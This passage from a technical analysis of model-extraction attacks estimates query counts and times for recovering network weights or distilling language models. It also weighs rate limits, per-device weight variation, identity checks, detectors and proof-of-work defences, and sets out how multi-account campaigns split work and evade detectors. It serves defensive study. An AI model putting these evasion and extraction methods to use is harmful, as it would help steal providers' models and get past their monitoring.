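| 100 a day | none | exposed layer; masked layer; classifier copy with images | everything else |

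A live camera effect needs 30 queries a second, and a limit that high stops only the two label-only attacks that need the most queries. A keyboard can work with 10,000 queries a day. At that limit, an attack on a shallow network that takes 27 hours at 30 queries a second would take ten months, and one device could not feasibly extract the eight-layer networks.

The cut-offs matter most in the middle of the table. If a product has a ten-year life, a limit of one query a second no longer stops the attack on the eight-layer digit network, which takes 9.1 years at that rate. If rivals overtake a language model in seven weeks, a limit of one exchange a second might make a 16-million-exchange campaign pointless, though few API customers could accept a limit that low. The attacks on the exposed layer and on the classifier, using suitable images to copy it, each take a month or less even at 100 queries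 a day, so the limit matters for hardly any product.

On a paid API, cost can put an attack in the last column even when time alone would not. Extracting the CIFAR-10 network takes just under a year at 30 queries a second. At $1 per 1,000 queries, the attack would cost $935,000, far more than a network with 25,104 weights is worth.

### Networks of commercial size

None of these times applies to a complete network of the size that companies sell. The fully recovered networks have at most about 100,000 weights, and scaling up their counts gives wildly different answers depending on which one is the starting point. An image classifier the size of ResNet18 has about 11 million weights. At 30 queries a second, the three ratios measured on small networks would give:

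| Starting point | Queries per weight or parameter | Time for 11 million |
|---|---|---|
| 784-128-1, scores | 30 | 4 months |
| CIFAR-10 network, eight layers of 8, scores | 37,000 | 430 years |
| Digit network, six layers of 16, labels | 7.5 million | 87,000 years |

None of the three is a reliable forecast. The number of queries needed depends on depth, width and input size as well as the number of weights, and Ito and colleagues argue that it can grow exponentially with depth when the attacker sees only labels. Today's methods might also fail on such a network however many queries they used. For example, more queries wouldn't remove the rounding errors that limited Liu and colleagues.

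Extraction can fail for reasons other than a shortage of queries. In *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026), Biswas, Ojha and colleagues tried to rebuild two CIFAR-10 classifiers using information that no outside attacker would have, including gradients, hidden activations and some of the true weights. They then trained the partial reconstructions further on the originals' labels. The rebuilt models agreed with the originals on only 56.4% and 58.3% of test predictions, which was better than the distillation baseline but far below the 98.9% to 99.9% reached on the two smallest artificial networks. Other methods might do better with the same access, so the result doesn't prove that larger networks are safe.

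Published attacks on commercial language models have recovered weights only from the output layer. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2024 that recovering that layer of gpt-3.5-turbo would take 400 million queries, which is 154 days at 30 queries a second or nearly 13 years at one a second. They wrote that they did not expect to steal an entire production model bit for bit.

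## Can one attacker be held to one user's limit?

A provider can cap an account or a device, but an attacker with many of either can divide the work among them. The campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026 used about 24,000 accounts. At the same limit per account, that many would finish the attacks from the single-user table in these times:

| Attack | Queries per account | One a second | 10,000 a day | 100 a day |
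|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-128-1 network, scores | 124 | 2 minutes | first day | second day |
| 16-million-exchange campaign | 667 | 11 minutes | first day | 7 days |
| CIFAR-10 network, eight layers of 8, scores | 39,000 | 11 hours | fourth day | 390 days |
| Digit network, four layers of 16, labels | 222,000 | 2.6 days | 22 days | 6 years |
| Digit network, six layers of 16, labels | 4.4 million | 51 days | 1.2 years | 120 years |

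The two label-only attacks would take 169 and 3,350 years on one account at one query a second. Using more accounts would shorten the attacks but not reduce their total cost. At $1 per 1,000 queries, the attack on the four-layer network would still cost $5.3 million, or $222 for each of about 24,000 accounts.

An attacker who can wait longer needs far fewer accounts. To finish within three years at one query per second per account, the four-layer attack needs 57 accounts and the six-layer attack needs about 1,120.

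Few per-account limits would stop 667 exchanges over six weeks. That averages 16 a day, fewer than many people have with a chatbot. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) cites a later campaign that sent almost 300,000 customer requests through 5,380 accounts, or about 56 each. Banning accounts one at a time doesn't end such a campaign either. Anthropic found that new accounts replaced the banned ones. It also found that one reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the campaign's traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

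### Why the work divides so well

Almost all the queries in the label-only attacks go into independent searches for intersection spaces. Each account can start from its own pair of inputs, and the attacker compares the results offline.

Each space takes about 265,000 queries, so an account limited to one query a second needs three days per space. The four-layer attack uses only 20,000 spaces, so 4,000 of the 24,000 accounts would go unused, and the collection would take 3.1 days instead of 2.6. The attacker can avoid this by splitting the work on a single space among accounts. On a network with 784 inputs, measuring the boundary's direction on both sides of a fold takes 1,568 separate searches, which can run at the same time. Only the walk along the boundary and the steps within each search have to happen in order.

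An attacker with score access has to finish one layer before starting the next, but can split the search for critical points within a layer in the same way. Distillation is even easier to split, because each prompt produces a usable answer on its own.

### Counting queries on a device

On a device, the query counter must be inside the secure hardware, survive restarts and never return to an earlier value. Otherwise the owner can roll it back, as with MLCapsule.

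A hardware counter that only goes up prevents this, but permanent memory wears out if the device writes to it too often. A live camera effect that recorded every query would write 2.6 million times a day. The secure hardware could instead count queries in blocks of 10,000, adding each block to the permanent counter before answering any of its queries and tracking them in temporary memory. That takes about 260 writes a day. An attacker gains nothing by cutting the power, because the unused part of the block is lost. An honest user who restarts the phone every day could lose up to 11 million queries over three years. That hardly matters for a camera effect with a quota of 2.8 billion, but it would use up a quota of 110,000, so features that people use less often need smaller blocks.

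A daily quota needs a clock, unlike a lifetime quota. If the secure hardware relies on a clock that the owner can set, the owner can get around the daily cap by moving the clock forward a day whenever the allowance runs out. The provider could send signed timestamps from a server, but then the feature would stop working offline.

The secure hardware needs only a timer to enforce a limit of one query a second. It waits a second after every answer and starts a new wait after every restart. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) mentions a related technique called proof of elapsed time, in which a processor proves that it has waited for a set period. The technique requires special secure instructions, which the paper describes as increasingly common in consumer processors.

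### Giving each device different weights

If every device holds the same weights, a lifetime quota of 95 million queries per device would stop an attacker with one phone from extracting the four-layer network, but not an attacker with 57 phones. At an illustrative $200 each, those phones would cost $11,400.

A provider could prevent this by giving each device slightly different weights. Suppose a neuron has the weights a on one phone and a + e on another. It switches where

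a · x + b = 0 on the first phone, and (a + e) · x + b = 0 on the second.

These are two different planes. In the label-only attack, two folds determine a neuron's plane only if both lie on it, so combining one fold from each phone would give a plane that matches neither phone's neuron. With score access, the attacker could read half of a neuron's weights from each phone, but if e changes the weights by 1%, the halves will be mismatched by about 1%, an error far too large for recovering deeper layers.

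The attacker would then have to run the whole attack on a single device. A lifetime quota smaller than the query count would stop it, however many devices the attacker owned. A quota of 95 million would stop the score-based attacks on the two eight-layer networks and all three label-only attacks.

Changes of this size need not make the model noticeably worse. Rounding weights to 8 bits, a common way to save memory on phones, can shift each one by up to 0.4% of the largest weight in its layer. The changes must alter what the network computes, so reordering neurons or rescaling their weights would not be enough.

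Small random changes may not be enough, because they average out. An attacker could fit one set of weights to readings from many devices, and the error would shrink with the square root of the number of devices. With 10,000 devices, a 1% variation would leave an error of about 0.01%. That is still too large for deep networks, but an attacker might be able to start from that estimate and refine it on one device with few queries. None of the attacks described so far has been tested against this defence, so its strength is uncertain. It would do little against distillation, because an attacker could train a copy equally well on outputs from any mix of variants that match on almost every input.

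The closest experiments vary a model's outputs by account. *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (2023) protects encoders by transforming each account's outputs differently. To combine outputs from several accounts, an attacker has to learn to convert one account's outputs into another's, for instance by training a small network on inputs sent to both. *ADAGE* (2025) does something similar for models that analyse graphs (sets of linked items) and reports that perfect conversion is difficult and resource-intensive.

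The shared inputs use up part of each account's allowance. If the transformation were linear and each output had 512 numbers, learning it would take 512 shared inputs. An account with an allowance of 667 queries would have only 155 left for new inputs. The drawback for customers is that two teams with separate accounts could no longer compare their outputs directly.

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) presents a scheme for models that generate text or images. A language model normally picks each token partly at random, so an attacker who asks a question from 50 accounts gets 50 different answers to learn from. The scheme uses related random choices for similar questions from different accounts, so the extra answers add less information. Each account, taken alone, still gets answers with the same probabilities as before, so ordinary customers lose nothing. The scheme should help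 less if the attacker asks different questions from every account, and it does not protect a classifier that always returns the same answer to the same input.

### Checking who opens an account

Identity checks make extra accounts harder to get. ADAGE suggests that a trusted third party could confirm each user's identity. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes it says fraudsters used most. The US security agencies also want stronger checks, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

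The checks most hinder attackers who try to avoid detection by sending few queries from each of many accounts. At an illustrative $50 per verified identity, 24,000 accounts would cost $1.2 million, but 57 would cost $2,850, which is negligible beside a $5.3 million query bill. The checks also miss customers who buy access through a verified reseller.

Honest users have to hand over personal documents and wait for approval, and some will give up. Anthropic's February report doesn't include the number of fraudulent accounts its new checks have stopped.

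### Detecting extraction from an account's queries

A provider can also look for accounts whose queries resemble an attack. PRADA, published by Juuti and colleagues in 2019, assumes that the distances between an ordinary user's queries follow a bell curve. An attacker who mixes real and artificial inputs tends to send some that are unusually close together, which distorts the curve. VarDetect, a later system, gradually collects outlying queries and compares new queries with them. Dziedzic and colleagues point out that PRADA does not catch attackers who send only natural images. VarDetect assumes that an attacker's inputs look unlike the training data, which Cheng and colleagues doubt.

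Weight recovery should be easier to notice than distillation, because a binary search sends about 50 inputs that close in on a single point. Most published tests cover distillation. *HODA* (2021), which examines how difficult an account's inputs are to classify, caught every simulated attacker in one such test after 100 queries.

HODA concedes that an attacker could complete a 50,000-query attack with 500 accounts, but larger attacks would need an impractical number of accounts. At 100 queries per account, the 16-million-exchange campaign would take 160,000 accounts, and the four-layer label-only attack would take 53 million. If a detector could catch weight-recovery attacks within 100 queries per account, it would make label-only extraction infeasible.

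A ban turns a rate limit into a lifetime quota:

queries before the ban = rate × time to detection.

Khilar quotes Anthropic as saying that its classifiers often ban a distillation account less than two hours after it starts. Such fast detection helps much more when the rate limit is also low. At one exchange a second, an account could make 7,200 exchanges in two hours, so a campaign of 16 million would need about 2,200 accounts. But the output limit on Anthropic's Start tier allows 800 answers a minute at 500 tokens each, or 96,000 in two hours, so 167 accounts would be enough.

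In October 2026, Anthropic said that new safeguards had cut the amount of reasoning text distillers obtained to between a tenth and a hundredth of its earlier level. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that the company had banned tens of thousands of accounts and said its false-positive rate was below 0.1%. If that rate applies to accounts, a service with a million honest customers could wrongly flag up to 1,000 of them. When attackers are rare, most flagged accounts can be honest. If 50 of 100,000 accounts belong to attackers, a detector with a 0.1% false-positive rate flags about 100 honest accounts, so even if it catches every attacker, about two-thirds of the accounts it flags are honest.

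Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's figures, and a provider may have trouble checking its own. Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, tested a detector on simulated users, so the true attackers were known. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.993 against the truth. It scored only 0.313 against the incomplete labels a company's safety team would have, because it was more accurate than those labels.

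### Detecting accounts that work together

Detectors that judge each account separately miss an attacker who spreads queries thinly across many accounts. According to *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023), no extraction detector at the time combined evidence across users, which left all of them open to attacks from multiple accounts. Combining users' queries would create a privacy risk, because an attacker could check whether another user had sent a particular query by sending a similar one and observing the detector's reaction.

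In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) built a detector that looks each week for accounts whose questions shift towards the same topics and measures how unusual the group is compared with groups from earlier weeks. Khilar added 50 attacker accounts to real chatbot traffic, and each sent about as many queries as a typical user.

On 17 weeks of held-out data, the system caught simple campaigns in 86–100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. Per-account detectors caught almost none in earlier tests. When the attackers mixed in ordinary questions, the most robust version still caught them in 50–96% of weeks. Campaigns that escaped every detector improved a small copy at most 42% as much as an easily detected campaign did.

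These results depend on attackers making up 14–50% of the accounts in each test. When attackers made up 2.5% or less of accounts, Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable. Fifty attackers among 100,000 accounts would be 0.05%. When Khilar simulated honest customers using 3 or 10 accounts to test a model on a set of maths problems, the system raised a false alarm in about 80% of weeks.

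Timing can help a provider find the rest of a campaign's accounts once it has identified some of them. A campaign's software usually waits for one answer before it sends the next request. If eight such programs share 40 accounts, at most eight accounts are busy at once, and another starts soon after one goes quiet. Independent users don't take turns like this. In Khilar's tests, the system started with 20% of a campaign's accounts and monitored activity for 20 minutes. For several common ways of distributing requests among accounts, it then ranked a remaining campaign account above an unrelated one in 92–100% of comparisons.

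An attacker can avoid this by running a separate program for each account. Where quotas were tight and the attacker could run only a few programs at once, separate programs achieved 55–61% of the throughput that sharing did. A rate limit can therefore slow down an attacker who hides, even when it doesn't stop the attack. Companies that spread their own work over several accounts produce the same timing pattern, so the provider needs other evidence before it bans anyone.

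A provider could learn about an attacker's first few accounts from another company. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend comparing activity across model providers, clouds and resellers, because campaigns automatically switch to another route when one closes. Help Net Security's warning signs include constant use with no idle periods and new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum, but a security camera or an overnight batch job can look the same. Neither Anthropic's February report nor the Help Net Security article measures how much sharing improves detection. If one company flags an honest customer by mistake, that customer could lose access to several companies' services.

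### Making suspicious users do more work

Dziedzic and colleagues leave every account open but make users solve a puzzle before they can read an answer. The server sends a string of characters, and the user's computer tries different endings until a hash of the result starts with k zero bits. This takes 2^k attempts on average, so each extra bit doubles the work. The server can check the solution with a single hash.

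The server sets k by estimating how much an account has learned. The provider trains up to 250 models on parts of its data and has them vote on each query. A query counts as revealing more when the models disagree on it. The server compares the account's running total with what an ordinary user would have reached after the same number of queries, and the puzzles get exponentially harder as the difference grows.

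The table shows results for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The slowdowns are calculated from the reported times.

| User | Queries | Normal time | Time with puzzles | Slowdown | Accuracy of a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 9,000 | 2.5 minutes | 3 minutes | 1.2 times | 65.7% |
| Attacker with suitable images | 8,000 | 2.2 minutes | 2.7 minutes | 1.2 times | 91.7% |
| Attacker with images from another dataset | 30,000 | 8 minutes | 24 hours | 174 times | 87.8% |
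| Attacker with no images | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 9 times | 87.2% |

The attacker with suitable images gets the best copy and waits no longer than a customer, because their queries are of the same kind as a customer's. The puzzles delay the attacker with no images by 34 days, but a limit of one query a second would delay them by 231. Ordinary users' waiting times rose by 3% to 23% on the three datasets in the main results, and the designers aimed to keep them from doubling. The puzzles also use electricity and take longer on a slow computer.

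Computing time is cheap to rent. If one processor core costs an illustrative 5 cents an hour, solving the puzzles adds $1.20 to the cost of the 24-hour attack and $36 to the cost of the 34-day attack. Dziedzic, Kaleem and Papernot suggest that a provider could instead charge more for revealing queries, which would be harder to avoid with cheap hardware.

Splitting an attack across accounts weakens the defence because each account has its own running total of what the attacker has learned through it. Suppose an attacker has learned so much through one account that the next puzzle takes 1,024 seconds. If the attacker had instead learned a tenth as much through each of ten accounts, each account's next puzzle would take 2 seconds, assuming an exponential scale that starts at one second. Dziedzic and colleagues propose setting the puzzle difficulty for each query separately, so that splitting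 wouldn't help, but they left implementing and testing this to future work.

### Theoretical limits of detection

"Observational" defences judge users by the distribution of their queries. The computer scientist Ari Karchmer proved, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient defence of this kind can guarantee both free access for honest users and protection from every attacker, even for models no more complex than a moderately sized decision tree. In the proof, the attacker sends queries that no efficient test can distinguish from innocent ones, then decodes the answers with a secret used to create the queries. The proof doesn't show how to recover a ReLU network's weights with innocent-looking queries, and it doesn't cover defences that use other evidence, such as payment details or timing.

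Khilar proves a simpler limit that applies directly to distillation. Suppose groups of honest users behave exactly like a campaign in a share π of weeks, and the provider accepts false alarms in at most a share α of weeks. No test based on queries alone can catch the campaign in more than α/π of weeks. With α at 1% and π at 5%, any such test misses the campaign in at least 80% of weeks. An attacker who forwards real users' requests comes close to this case.

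An attacker who asks more of a particular kind of question than users normally do is easier to catch. In Khilar's data, 1.48% of ordinary questions were useful to a distiller, or about 290 over 12 weeks at 1,640 queries a week. If the provider knew which accounts to watch, the attacker could add only about 51 useful questions to that number before the best test would be expected to detect them. The number an attacker can add grows with the square root of total queries, so doubling it takes four times as many queries.

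*Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on detection for systems that compare each query with recent ones and flag those that are too similar. The paper covers attacks that alter an input until a model misclassifies it, not extraction, but weight recovery also relies on near-identical inputs.

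A live camera feed also contains near-identical inputs, so a detector with a loose similarity threshold flags neighbouring video frames along with the early steps of a binary search. A threshold tight enough to let the video through catches only the last steps, when the inputs are almost the same. A photo-sorting service can use a looser threshold because its users rarely send many copies of one picture. Distillers rarely send near-identical inputs either, so this kind of detector would seldom catch them at any threshold.

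## How far could query counts still fall?

A rate limit that stops today's attacks may not stop future ones that need fewer queries. But whatever form they take, those attacks will have to get their information from the model's answers. Each answer can carry only a limited amount of information, which sets a minimum number of queries.

### The counting bound

Suppose each answer takes one of K possible values. After one query, the attacker can tell at most K models apart, and after N queries at most K^N. Choosing each query in the light of earlier answers doesn't raise that number, because such a plan is a tree with K branches at every query and still has at most K^N ends. A network with B bits of parameters could be any of 2^B models, so identifying the right one requires K^N to be at least 2^B, or

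N ≥ B / log2(K).

The four-layer digit network that Ito and colleagues extracted from labels has 13,546 parameters. At 32 bits each, B is 433,472. A label from ten classes carries at most 3.32 bits, so the attacker needs at least

433,472 / 3.32 = about 130,000 queries.

The attack used 5.3 billion, or about 40,000 times as many.

The 784-128-1 network has 100,480 weights, or about 3.2 million bits at the same precision. Each query returns one 64-bit score, so extracting the weights takes at least about 50,000 queries. Carlini and colleagues used about 3 million, only 60 times that minimum.

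That gap is small mainly because the network is shallow. The CIFAR-10 network with eight layers of 8 neurons needs at least about 12,600 queries, even if the attacker reads only one score per answer, but extracting it took 935 million, 74,000 times as many. Extra layers of 16 neurons add few parameters, so they barely change the bound. The six-layer digit network's minimum is 136,000 queries, 4% above the four-layer network's, but extracting it took 20 times as many queries as extracting the four-layer network.

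The query count for an exposed layer can fall almost no further. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, solving the linear equations takes 769 queries. Each query returns 768 scores of 64 bits, so the minimum is 385.

The bound also depends on what the service returns. Chen, Dong and colleagues list five kinds of answer, from a bare label to the complete raw output. For the four-layer digit network, returning the label with its 64-bit score would lower the minimum from 130,000 queries to about 6,400, and returning all ten raw scores would lower it to about 680. Rounding the scores raises the minimum. With four decimal places, a score between 0 and 1 has 10,001 possible values, or 13.3 bits, and the minimum for the 784-128-1 network rises from 50,000 queries to 242,000.

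### Times at the bound

If an attack reached the bound, one account or device would need these times:

| Network | Minimum queries | 30 a second | One a second | 10,000 a day | 100 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, eight layers of 8, one score | 12,600 | 7 minutes | 3.5 hours | second day | 126 days |
| 784-128-1, one score | 50,000 | 28 minutes | 14 hours | 5 days | 1.4 years |
| Digits, four layers of 16, labels | 130,000 | 72 minutes | 36 hours | 13 days | 3.6 years |
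| Digits, six layers of 16, labels | 136,000 | 75 minutes | 38 hours | 14 days | 3.7 years |

At 10,000 queries a day, today's attack on the four-layer digit network would take 1,460 years. An efficient attack would remove nearly all of that delay. For these small networks, only the limit of 100 queries a day would then still cause much delay.

A lifetime quota below the bound can be safe against every possible attack. The quota of 110,000 queries that covers three years of face unlock is slightly too small to reveal all of the four-layer digit network's parameters at 32 bits. An attacker with two devices that hold the same weights would, in principle, have enough queries.

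Large models have a much higher minimum. Suppose a language model has a trillion parameters of 16 bits each and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Each token reveals at most 15 bits, so an attacker who sees only the chosen tokens needs at least 1.07 trillion of them. Collecting them would take about a year at the 2 million output tokens a minute that Anthropic's Scale tier allows for Opus 5.5, and would cost $27 million at an illustrative $25 per million tokens. The true minimum is probably much higher, because real text carries far less than 15 bits a token. But a rate limit this high wouldn't by itself rule out extraction, and the main obstacle for now is that nobody has published an attack of this kind.

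### Why the true minimum may differ

A good copy can take far fewer bits than an exact one. *Model Privacy* (Wang, Yang and Ding, 2025) defines the "necessary stealing sample size" as the smallest number of queries that reduces the copy's expected error to a chosen level ε. Raising ε lowers this number. In the paper's experiments with text classifiers built on language models such as BERT, an attacker could roughly match the original's accuracy with 5% as many queries as the original had training examples. The paper also cites a 2016 attack that copied a handwritten-digit classifier with 100 queries, for less than a dollar.

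Even weight recovery may not need 32 bits per parameter. Ito and colleagues recovered each weight vector to within about one part in 100,000, or roughly 17 bits. At that precision, the four-layer network's minimum falls to about 69,000 queries, below the face-unlock quota.

Symmetries make much less difference. An attacker doesn't need the scale of each of the 64 hidden neurons, which removes 64 numbers. Changes to the scores that leave every label the same remove another 18. Ignoring the order of the neurons within their layers removes about 177 bits. Together these come to less than 1% of the total and reduce the minimum by about 840 queries.

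The bound counts only information in the answers. An attacker who holds the device may also measure side channels, such as its power use or timing. Carlini and colleagues mention an earlier attack that sent no queries and copied models, though less precisely, by observing a processor's cache. Chen, Tang and colleagues cite newer work that combines side channels with label-only extraction.

The bound also does not guarantee that a practical attack exists. Enough answers may leave only one possible network, but finding it by trying all 2^433,472 parameter settings is impossible. Whether an attacker can find it in a reasonable time is a question for learning theory.

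### What learning theory adds

Daniely and Granot (2021), in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, prove that extraction can be efficient for shallow networks. Their attacker chooses the inputs and receives exact scores. For a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of d1 neurons, the number of queries grows in proportion to

d1 × d + d1 × log(1/δ),

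where δ is a small number that measures, among other things, how close together the network's bends can lie. The first term is the number of weights in the hidden layer, so the query count grows at about the same rate as the counting bound.

Like the attack by Carlini and colleagues, the algorithm finds bends by binary search and reads each neuron's weights, up to sign and scale, from the change in slope. But it searches along only one input axis, which every neuron's switching plane crosses exactly once, so it never measures the same neuron twice.

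It doesn't need to recover the signs, because

max(z, 0) − max(−z, 0) = z.

A neuron with the wrong sign therefore changes the copy only by a linear function plus a constant. The attacker measures the sum of these errors at the end with d + 1 queries and corrects them all at once.

For the 784-128-1 network, measuring the slope on both sides of every bend takes 128 × 2 × 785, or about 201,000, queries. With δ at 2^−20, the searches add roughly 11,000. The total is about a fourteenth of what Carlini and colleagues used and about four times the counting bound. At 10,000 queries a day, the attack would take 21 days instead of 297.

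An ordinary computer couldn't run the algorithm as written. With that δ, the search starts about a million units from zero and takes steps as small as 2^−40. Representing both requires about 60 binary digits, but a 64-bit floating-point number has only 53. Daniely and Granot acknowledge that limited output precision may spoil the reconstruction and call their work mostly theoretical.

They also give an algorithm for networks with two hidden layers, which they call "three-layer" because they count the output layer. As in Liu and colleagues' attack, the attacker tells the layers apart by checking which switching planes bend, here by testing each candidate plane on the far side of every other candidate. The planes that stay flat give the first layer. The attacker can then choose inputs for the second layer and treat it as a network with one hidden layer.

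The number of queries is polynomial but can still be large. The number of candidate planes can grow in proportion to the product of the two layers' widths, so doubling both widths can quadruple the number of planes and multiply the number of tests by 16. The proof also requires that the first layer be no wider than the input and that small changes to its outputs always affect the score. Most networks meet the second condition if the second hidden layer is at least 3.5 times as wide as the first, but many classifiers narrow from layer to layer.

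*Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (2021) also lets the attacker choose inputs. Its algorithm requires no conditions on the weights but guarantees only an approximate copy, with accuracy measured on random Gaussian inputs. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) studies attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens.

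Other results show that some networks are hard to learn. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, prove three such results, but only one covers an attacker who chooses the inputs:

| Hidden layers | What the learner receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two | approximate averages over random inputs | the number of requests grows faster than any polynomial, unless the averages are extremely precise |
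| Two | scores for random inputs | no efficient learner, if a problem called Learning with Rounding is hard |
| Six | scores for any chosen inputs | no efficient learner, if a standard assumption called decisional Diffie-Hellman holds |

The first two results don't contradict Daniely and Granot, whose attacker can place inputs exactly where the network bends and whose theorem excludes some networks. Carlini and colleagues cite another result, that learning networks with random weights gets exponentially harder with depth. It also concerns learners who receive statistical averages, so it doesn't cover chosen queries.

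The result for chosen inputs uses a pseudorandom function, a keyed function whose outputs nobody can efficiently tell from random ones. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues build a network that computes such a function on strings of zeros and ones, then extend it to real-valued inputs without giving the attacker extra information. Anyone who could learn the network efficiently could predict the function's outputs and break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues call the attacker's requests "label queries", but the answers are numerical scores.

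This result concerns how much computation an attacker needs, not how many queries. If the function had a 128-bit key and gave one bit per answer, a few hundred answers would almost certainly be enough to rule out every other key, but finding the right one would still mean searching up to 2^128 keys. A rate limit does not make that search any harder.

Trained classifiers probably don't resemble these networks. Carlini and colleagues point out that cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that resist chosen-input attacks, while nobody designs neural networks to resist them. Ito and colleagues have since extracted trained networks with six hidden layers, so depth alone doesn't make extraction hard. Learning theory therefore gives providers little reason to expect query counts to stay high.

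### How fast have counts fallen?

The largest measured drop on a single network came in 2020, when Carlini and colleagues extracted the 210-weight network with 2^16 queries instead of 2^22. On networks with one hidden layer, they used more queries to get greater precision. The score-based attacks described above came later and mostly extracted deeper networks, so their query counts don't show a trend for any one network.

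Label-only counts have fallen further, at least in theory. For a network the size of the four-layer digit network, the count fell from about 2^79, using the 2024 formula from Chen, Dong and colleagues, to 2^32.3 in 2026. Most of that fall came when Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues replaced the exponential method later in 2024. The count can't fall that far again, because the bound is only a factor of about 2^15 below the current count.

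Much of the other progress has reduced only computation. The sign tests by Canales-Martínez and colleagues and the faster sorting by Chen, Tang and colleagues shortened the offline work but did not reduce the number of queries. The angle method that Ito and colleagues use for signs reduces both computation and queries.

Reducing the computation required can still turn an impossible attack into one that only a rate limit delays. In 2025, Ito and colleagues said that reliably extracting models from labels despite numerical errors was still an open problem. The following year, they did it on small trained networks.

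A further large cut in queries looks possible. To extract the four-layer network, Ito and colleagues measured 20,000 folds, about 313 for each of its 64 hidden neurons. On each side of every fold, they measured all 784 components of the boundary's direction. Once the attacker knows the first layer, every such direction must be a combination of that layer's 16 weight vectors, so about 16 searches per direction should be enough instead of 784.

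With two folds per neuron and 50 queries per search, the first layer would take about 2.5 million queries and the other three hidden layers about 150,000 combined. This total is 2,000 times smaller than the number of queries the actual attack used. Nobody has tested the estimate. It also leaves out the queries needed to follow the boundary, measure neurons the attacker already has and cope with numerical errors. Even if those increased the total tenfold, the attack would need about 27 million queries.

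The next table shows the factor by which today's query counts would have to fall for one device to finish within three years. The last row gives the largest reduction the counting bound allows at 32 bits per parameter.

| Limit | Four-layer digits, labels | Six-layer digits, labels | Eight-layer CIFAR-10, scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 a second | 1.9 | 37 | already possible |
| One a second | 56 | 1,100 | 10 |
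| 10,000 a day | 490 | 9,600 | 85 |
| 100 a day | 49,000 | 960,000 | 8,500 |
| Largest possible reduction | 41,000 | 780,000 | 74,000 |

The 27-million-query version of the four-layer attack would take about ten months at one query a second and more than seven years at 10,000 queries a day. Without the tenfold allowance, the attack would take nine months at the slower rate.

The record is too short to predict when such an attack might appear. An attack on the four-layer network would fit under the 10,000-a-day limit in about nine years if label-only counts halved every year, or in less than three if they fell tenfold every year. A provider whose product will stay in use for ten years should not treat today's query count as a safety margin.
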